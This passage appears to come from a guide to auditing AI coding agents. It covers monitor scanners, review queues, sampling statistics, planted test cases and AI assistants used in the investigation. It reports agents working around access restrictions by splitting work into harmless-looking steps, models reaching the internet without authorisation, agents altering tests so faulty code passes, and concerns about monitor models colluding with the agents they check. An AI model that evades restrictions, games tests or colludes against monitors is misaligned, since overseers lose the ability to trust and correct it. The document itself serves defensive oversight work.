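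It is a strong assumption that the two scanners make errors independently. Suppose the agent creates a temporary folder called `backup` and deletes it ten minutes later. The first scanner wrongly flags the run because of the folder's name, and a second model that reads the same transcript could easily make the same mistake. The table shows what happens if the second scanner repeats some of the first one's false alarms.

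| False alarms the second scanner repeats | Innocent runs left | Real cases left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 1 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 10% | 20 | 3.2 | 14% |
| 50% | 100 | 3.2 | 3% |

A check that uses different evidence is more likely to make different mistakes. When an agent deletes a folder, a query could look up whether the agent created it earlier in the same run. This query doesn't interpret text, so the name `backup` can't affect the result.

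The company could instead send a case to a person if either scanner flags it. If the scanners' errors are independent, the two would miss only 1% of real cases, but they would flag about 400 innocent runs. This rule also works less well when the scanners share errors. If the second scanner misses half of the cases that the first one misses, the pair misses 5%.

The second arrangement also takes much more computing, because both scanners have to read all 40,000 runs, whereas in the first, one scanner reads only the 204 that the other flagged. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the overhead of OpenAI's expanded monitoring at 20% during development.

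### Severity, queues and escalation

A severity level describes how much harm a behaviour does if the flag is right, and how hard that harm is to undo. The coding company could use four levels.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent sends customer data to an unknown host | Stop the run and call the security engineer on duty |
| High | The agent deletes files that nobody can restore | The auditor and the repository's owner review it the same day |
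| Medium | The agent alters a test so that faulty code passes | The auditor reviews it within a week |
| Low | The agent claims a check it skipped, but the developer can see this at a glance | The auditor reads a sample each month |

The order of the queue should depend on both the severity of the flagged behaviour and the chance that the flag is right. If an improper deletion costs the company €50,000 on average and 1.8% of deletion flags are real, the expected loss per flag is €900. If an altered test costs €2,000 and one flag in four is real, the expected loss is €500. The auditor should therefore read the deletion flag first, although it is much more likely to be a false alarm. The costs are guesses, but rough figures are usually enough to order the queue.

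If the queue never empties, a strict order means that nobody reads the flags at the bottom. The company could reserve a tenth of its reading time for flags picked at random from the lower levels. This would also show whether the scanner has been rating serious cases as minor.

Flags with the same cause should enter the queue as one case. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. The break-in set off about 1,100 alerts. A coding agent that retries a forbidden command all night could fill a queue in the same way.

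Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority. SOCs usually have a playbook that lists what analysts should check and whom to contact. Authority can matter more than speed. An analyst at an outside security provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut anything down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. In such a case, a faster monitor would save a few minutes at most. Giving the reviewer a clear rule for pausing a run might save hours, and wrongly pausing a coding run does the company little harm.

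Some problems require action beyond the run in which they were found. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model internally saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The coding company's playbook should likewise specify who can suspend an agent version and after how many confirmed cases.

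### How little people read at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on how it monitors its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that after each session a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking processes the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, assigns a category and severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

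Fewer than 1,000 of the moderate cases arose in ordinary work, because many came from staff deliberately provoking the agents to test the system. Most of the behaviour involved agents working around restrictions to finish what a user had asked for. One agent tried several ways around an access restriction, including splitting its work into steps that looked harmless on their own, before it chose a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them.

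OpenAI's monitor finishes its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session, though a person may take longer. Less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, but that could still be as many as 20,000 of every 20 million runs. These runs come mainly from custom or local setups, so they may differ from the rest.

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give later figures for Anthropic. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in 1,000. After models filter and summarise the flags, people read about 50 of the transcripts. That is one in 2,000 of those flagged, and models make nearly all the decisions about which ones people see. Anthropic hasn't extensively tested the summarising and human review steps, so nobody outside the company can tell how many real cases those steps miss.

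Under this arrangement, reviewers would also fall behind if serious flags suddenly increased. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident at 50 a week would take years, although they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

Companies can also search old records once they know what to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which models had reached the open internet without authorisation during security tests. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review by Anthropic's models and other tools. Anthropic reported four incidents, one of which happened in January but wasn't discovered until August. The need for old transcripts in a search like this is a good reason not to delete unflagged runs too soon.

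### Reading runs that nobody flagged

Reading random unflagged runs, as with the scanner for false claims, puts a limit on how much the scanners can be missing. If a share p of runs contains a behaviour, the chance that n random runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An auditor who spends 75 hours reading 300 random unflagged runs and finds no improper deletions can be 95% confident that the rate among such runs is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. But 1% of the roughly 39,800 unflagged runs is still almost 400, a hundred times the number of deletions the company is worried about.

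To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 runs, which would take one person nearly four years. For June alone, reading about 21,000 runs would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the month's four cases. Neither sample size is practical. A random sample is useful for checking that the scanners aren't missing something common, but it can't do much for rare behaviour.

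Reading 300 runs a month for a year and finding nothing would lower the limit to about 1 in 1,200, provided that neither the agent nor the scanners changed much. The limit also depends on how reliably the reader recognises the behaviour. If the reader would notice only 80% of cases, finding nothing in 300 runs gives a limit of 1.25% rather than 1%.

Choosing the runs more cleverly helps if the auditor has some idea where missed cases might be. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged runs contain a command that deletes something and 37,800 don't. The auditor has time for 300 runs and can choose them in three ways:

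- **Random:** every run has the same chance.
- **Stratified:** the auditor divides the runs into groups and reads a fixed number from each, here 150 with deletion commands and 150 without.
- **Risk-weighted:** each run's chance depends on a risk score. Here runs with deletion commands are about 95 times as likely to be chosen, so about 250 of the 300 contain one.

Suppose the scanners have missed 20 cases. The table gives the chance of finding at least one.

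| Method | All 20 contain a deletion command | None of the 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14% | 14% |
| Stratified | 79% | 8% |
| Risk-weighted | 93% | 3% |

Risk-weighting is the best way to choose cases if the risk score is right, but the worst if it is wrong. For example, it would do badly if the agent deleted files by running a script whose name didn't suggest deletion. A stratified sample is a reasonable compromise because it guarantees that people review some cases from every group.

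The auditor also has to account for the unequal chances of selection when estimating the number of missed cases. In the risk-weighted sample, each run with a deletion command represents 8 runs, and each of the others represents 756. If the auditor finds three cases, all with deletion commands, the estimate is 24 missed cases. Dividing three by the 300 sampled runs would instead give 1%, or about 400 missed cases. A single case among the other runs would add 756 to the estimate, so a risk-weighted sample is a poor way to measure behaviour that the score doesn't predict.

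### Employee reports and planted cases

OpenAI compared its monitor with reports from its own staff. According to Tarre, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and had found others. This is evidence that the monitor catches the kind of behaviour employees notice, but its strength depends on the number of reports, which the article doesn't give. For example, by the rule of three, a monitor that caught all of 30 reported cases could still miss up to 10% of similar ones.

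The comparison provides almost no information about behaviour that employees don't notice. AISI's test of its cheating scanner had the same weakness. Employees and the monitor may both miss a small, plausible change to a file, which would then appear in neither list. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much its monitor misses in real use.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known faults, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, among agents' real work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto the X-ray screens of working staff. Apollo Research has run such tests on automatic reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

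The coding company already stages an altered test each month to check its query. It could also add staged cases to the reviewers' queue without telling them which are staged. If reviewers dismissed five out of 20 staged deletions, the company would know that reviewers miss cases as well as the scanner. The result would probably still be too favourable, since people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

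### Opening a case

Reviewers need to see quickly what the agent did, why the scanner flagged it and what else was going on. The analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews complained that commercial tools often gave a one-sentence description and no reason for the alarm. The analysts also lacked context about the business. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before finding out that the customer had just bought that company.

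For an improper deletion, the first screen could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | While freeing disk space, the agent deleted `exports/2025`, which it had not created |
| Cited steps | 14 (the disk is full), 17 (the agent runs `rm -r exports/2025`), 22 (the final message doesn't mention the deletion) |
| Request | "The build fails. Please fix it." |
| Context | The finance team created the folder eight months ago, and it has no backup |

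The steps a scanner cites should link to the transcript, with a few steps visible on either side. The scanner's summary can be wrong, and a reviewer who reads it first may look only for evidence that supports it. Showing the cited steps before the summary may be better, at least for severe cases.

Reviewers need to be able to find relevant information quickly. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own workplace. Several complained of missing information, such as who owned an internet address. Nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment database, but they had trouble finding it under time pressure.

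The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 judgements, or 83%, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm caused by software developers' normal traffic, but only one could explain why it was harmless. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%, which makes the 83% less impressive. Analysts had about five minutes per case, so some may have understood more than they wrote down.

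The layout of a transcript can make facts easier to find. AgentGUI, a program for watching and directing agents, visually separates reasoning, messages, tool calls and results, and shows on a timeline how the agent spent its time. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people questions about two runs each, one displayed in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. One participant's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The questions asked for facts, such as what the agent had produced, so the study doesn't show that people judge an agent's conduct better with AgentGUI. If the whole review sped up as much as these lookups, the 204 deletion flags would take about 32 hours instead of 51.

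### Recording the decision

A reviewer who closes a case with "looks fine" leaves the next person to start again. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) offers a better example in its template for a language model that extracts incidents from coding sessions. Each record must state what the developer wanted, what the agent did instead, how the developer corrected it and what the consequences were. It must also include at least one supporting quotation and make sense to someone who doesn't reopen the session.

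The record of a person's decision also needs fields for the verdict, reason, severity, reviewer, date, scanner version and any action taken. The verdict should have more options than yes or no, because different outcomes need different repairs.

| Verdict | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Repair the damage and look for similar runs |
| Blocked attempt | Keep the safeguard and find out why the agent tried |
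| Benign trigger | Add the missing context, or a narrow exemption |
| False alarm | Correct the scanner |
| Undecidable | Record what was missing, and start logging it |

Writing down the reason takes a minute or two, and it lets the company check its reviewers. Each month a second person could judge 20 closed cases without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. If the two often disagree, the rubric is probably unclear. If they agree on the verdict but give different reasons, at least one may have been guessing, as many analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study seem to have done.

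## Using AI assistants to run the investigation

It would take people 120,000 hours to read the coding company's 40,000 runs, and the company doesn't have enough staff to do it. If a language model cost $2 per million tokens, it could read all 2.4 billion tokens in those runs for $4,800, and the company could repeat the reading whenever somebody thought of a better question.

An AI assistant can also do the rest of the analyst's work. For example, the auditor could ask whether the coding agent deleted anything in June that it shouldn't have.

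1. The assistant searches for deletion commands and gets 2,000 runs.
2. It reads 50 of them and notices that the agent mostly deletes folders it made itself.
3. It changes the query to exclude those deletions, which leaves 300 runs.
4. A model reads each of the 300 and notes what the agent deleted, who had created it and whether the developer had asked for the deletion.
5. The assistant writes a report on nine suspicious runs and cites the step where each deletion happened.

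At 15 minutes per run, the auditor would need 75 hours to review the 300 runs alone.

### Two assistants as their makers describe them

The Docent Agent from Transluce works this way on collections of agent runs. Users start it from a coding tool such as Claude Code or Cursor. It combines queries and model readings in an analysis plan, and its report cites the runs behind every claim. Transluce advises users to define their terms. In one example, the user asks for "actionable" failures, meaning ones specific enough to give a developer a clear next step. The agent has a model name the main failure in each transcript, groups the answers, and keeps dividing the groups until they are that specific.

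Each step can cite only what it received directly. If one step summarises 300 runs and the next groups the summaries, the second step can't cite the original messages, so the auditor has to trace them through the plan. Transluce's example requests also tell the agent to accept its own changes to the plan and go straight to the report. This is convenient, but the auditor then sees the queries only after the agent has reached its conclusions.

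*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant that answers employees' questions about OpenAI's own data, which is spread across 70,000 datasets. It finds the relevant tables, writes the SQL and links its answer to the query results. If a query returns no rows because of a faulty join or filter, the assistant looks for the mistake and tries again. It can also read company documents and save corrections for later use.

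The documents can matter as much as the data. When an employee asked why connector use had dipped in December, the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025. An assistant with only the data might have reported the dip as a real decline in use. However, a wrong correction, once saved, could affect every later investigation.

OpenAI tests the agent on questions for which people have written a correct query, and compares the agent's query and results with the correct ones. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the agent passes, so their article is more useful as a description of the test than as evidence of the agent's accuracy.

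### What security analysts delegate

SOCs have used such assistants for longer. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. In 31% of the queries, analysts wanted help with a command, usually an explanation of what it did. In another 22%, they asked the model to write or improve text. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

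The analysts mostly made that decision themselves, but they had little choice, because GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems and company rules barred confidential data from the queries. The study, which eSentire partly funded, didn't measure speed or accuracy.

In a more recent, publicly funded study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a university SOC. It searched the logs itself, looked up internet addresses and drafted the report that closes each case. Six analysts used it on 108 cases. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases, but kept its recommended action in only 69% and its verdict in 67%.

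Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a type of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant could not have learned it from any of its tools.

At first the analysts used the assistant for only three cases in more than four weeks, and one analyst repeated its lookups by hand. Use increased after Banstola and colleagues made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which analysts could check at a glance. Nobody independently checked the final verdicts, so the study measures how much analysts relied on the assistant but not whether that reliance was justified.

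The three analysts who used the assistant most estimated that it saved them 30–50% of their time. Their median times per case were about 8, 10 and 21 minutes, but the only baseline for manual work was the analysts' own estimates. The analyst with the 21-minute median had estimated that a routine case took 8 minutes without the assistant.

Microsoft tested its own product in a randomised trial, which Edelman, Bono and colleagues describe in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*. Participants were set four tasks, including summarising an incident and analysing a script. Ndichu and colleagues report that the 149 novices worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with the assistant, but caution that the vendor ran the evaluation unblinded. Dropzone AI, another vendor, also reports faster and more accurate work in its *CSA Benchmark Study*, in which 148 participants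 investigated two alerts.

Experienced auditors may gain less from AI assistants. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a security trial in which experts were about 26% slower with assistance on one response task.

### When a search finds nothing

An assistant that can search has to decide when it has searched enough. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this decision by replaying four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. The assistant received one alert at a time and had to find its own evidence before dismissing the alert or passing it to a person. The attack produced 225 of the 1,247 alerts.

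The researchers tried five common designs, all using GPT-4.1. Even the best dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40.4%. This design was also the simplest, with at most three searches and no review of its answer. The design that used the most computing had the worst overall score.

Empty search results were a large part of the problem. One design, which chose each search based on the last result, dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search found records and 99% when none did. The assistant took an empty result to mean that nothing had happened, although it might have searched for the wrong name or time. The coding company's first query for altered tests missed edits made through the shell, so it could mislead an assistant in the same way.

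Asking the assistant to review its own answers reduced accuracy. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The reviewing model usually had no new evidence and only reinterpreted what it had already read.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with separate roles. One model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second receives the evidence and the verdict, but not the first model's private reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the final decision or requests another round of searching. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or if its search was sufficiently complete. It missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, while the other designs passed 8.5–14.0%.

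The improvement is probably smaller on new data, because the researchers designed the system after studying failures on these same alerts. Two kinds of scanning also accounted for 220 of the 225 alerts. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so the error rates are a poor guide to how today's assistants would perform, but it is worth testing any of them for the mistake of trusting an empty search.

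Models do much better when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 97–98% of alerts correctly on two datasets when given the relevant network records, but one dataset contained only five real attacks, of which GPT-5 caught four. GPT-5 was also a stronger model than those that had to search for evidence, so searching may not explain the whole difference.

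### How a wrong report can look right

Most of the errors in the university SOC were easy to see, but two were not. One alert linked to a page about known malware as background reading, and the assistant reported the malware as if it were on the computer. In the other, the assistant named a suspicious web address that wasn't in the alert or any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

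Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners and had them rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance ranked first in almost every interview, and a few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output. One manager described how people skip a review once because the tool has been working well, and then keep skipping it. The interviews record opinions, but a controlled experiment supports the concern about over-reliance.

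In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) reports another trial by Microsoft of its own product. The trial randomly divided 167 analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 suspicious emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group worked without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts, each with a plausible reason, such as one borrowed from a similar email.

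| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly called malicious | also called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Rightly called harmless | also called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly called malicious | made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly called harmless | made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

Analysts weren't much influenced when the agent called an email malicious, but they often believed it when it wrongly cleared one. Bono concludes that people should stop reviewing the emails that the agent clears. In the trial, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that rule accounts for 83% of the gain. The rule may suit a team with many emails to review and an accurate agent. But an auditor needs to know what the assistant misses, and so should review some cleared runs without seeing its verdict.

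Transcripts also contain the audited agent's own explanations, which the assistant may repeat as fact. Suppose the coding agent deletes `exports/2025` and writes "Removing old temporary files." If the assistant repeats this, the auditor will have no reason to open the run. Security studies are little help here because intruders seldom explain themselves in logs. A sensible precaution is to have the assistant cite a tool call or system record for every statement about what happened, and present the agent's explanations as claims.

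Transcripts also include web pages, files and messages written by outsiders, which may contain instructions aimed at any model that reads them (prompt injection). Several of Thurner and colleagues' participants raised this danger without being asked, but the interviews didn't test it. The university's assistant could only read from the SOC's systems, so a bad run could waste an investigation but couldn't change anything in those systems. Read-only access is a good safeguard for an auditor's assistant too, although injected instructions could still distort its conclusions.

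The last drawback, which takes longer to appear, is that hunters may learn less when an assistant reads the logs for them. They rely on knowledge they never write down, and they acquire much of it by reading logs. One of the university's analysts eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," but also said that the assistant left more time for examining cases in depth.

Using an assistant doesn't necessarily prevent learning. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people who worked on phishing or intrusion detection. With a language model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms in phishing detection and missed fewer attacks in intrusion detection, and some of what they learned carried over when they worked alone. The experiment was short, so it can't show what happens to experts who delegate most of their reading for years.

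### A model that checks its own kind

The assistant may run on the same model as the agent it investigates, and people monitor that model because they don't fully trust it. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. One critic objected to the use of the company's strongest model as the monitor, arguing that the model might not report itself if it began to scheme.

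Marcus Williams, who works on this monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company should measure it. He still favoured using the strongest models as the main monitors, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from models focusing too much on completing the task or appearing to complete it. Several monitors, including older models, also check each run. The critic welcomed this combination. Another participant warned that small versions of a new model might be less independent, because developers train them from the larger model and could pass on its faults.

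A company's older models may share blind spots with its newest one, since the company probably trained them on similar data. The company can measure how much the older models add as monitors by counting the confirmed cases that they flagged and the newest model missed.

Ordinary mistakes are easier to deal with than collusion. One model filled every role in Tsegai and colleagues' system, yet the final judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones. Starting from a separate context apparently helped the model check its own work. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model had a reason to hide something. As with scanners, a model from another developer could provide a more independent check.

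### Checking the assistant's report

The auditor can begin with the nine runs cited in the deletion report. Opening all nine takes a little over two hours and shows whether the cited steps support the claims. The auditor can also open a few runs that the assistant read but didn't cite. This advice is untested. The university study found that visible evidence made analysts more willing to use a report, but not that it made their verdicts more accurate.

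Rerunning the queries can reveal mistakes that don't show in the citations, such as a wrong date range or a limit that cut off half the results. According to Transluce, a Docent analysis plan is an ordinary Python script, so the auditor can read, edit and rerun it. If a query returned nothing, the auditor should test it on a run known to contain the behaviour. OpenAI uses hand-written queries to test its data agent, but without published results it is hard to say how many errors this catches.

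The company can prevent some mistakes by giving the assistant queries that worked in earlier hunts. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) found in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* that a model's verdicts were significantly more accurate with a workflow of predefined queries and a restricted set of log tools than without it. OpenAI also got better results by restricting its agent's tools, but found that very detailed instructions made its answers worse. Supplying tested queries and letting the assistant decide when to use them would fit both findings.

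The auditor can plant known cases to measure what the assistant misses, as with the queries and the human reviewers. These should include harmless deletions, because otherwise an assistant that flagged every deletion would get a perfect score. In both the Microsoft trial and the replayed attack, researchers used cases with known answers to expose errors.

A person should also read a sample of runs without seeing the assistant's verdicts. The most direct evidence for this is the Microsoft trial, although it involved emails and the vendor ran it. If the sample contained 20 runs that the assistant had wrongly cleared, then at the trial's rates a reader who saw the verdicts would miss about nine of them, and one who didn't would miss about three. Blind readers would also wrongly flag 35% of the harmless runs instead of 14%, so whenever they disagree with the assistant, they should reread the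 run alongside the assistant's evidence. Regular blind reading also keeps the auditor familiar with the runs.

The assistant is also an agent, so the company should log its runs as carefully as it logs the coding agent's, including which transcripts the assistant read. Tsegai and colleagues' system keeps a similar record, but its good results come from the whole design, so they don't show how much the record contributes.

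The company should store the assistant's draft as well as the final report. In 26 of the 108 university cases, analysts deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain. They may often have been right to do so, but someone who later read only the final report couldn't tell that the verdict had been in doubt.
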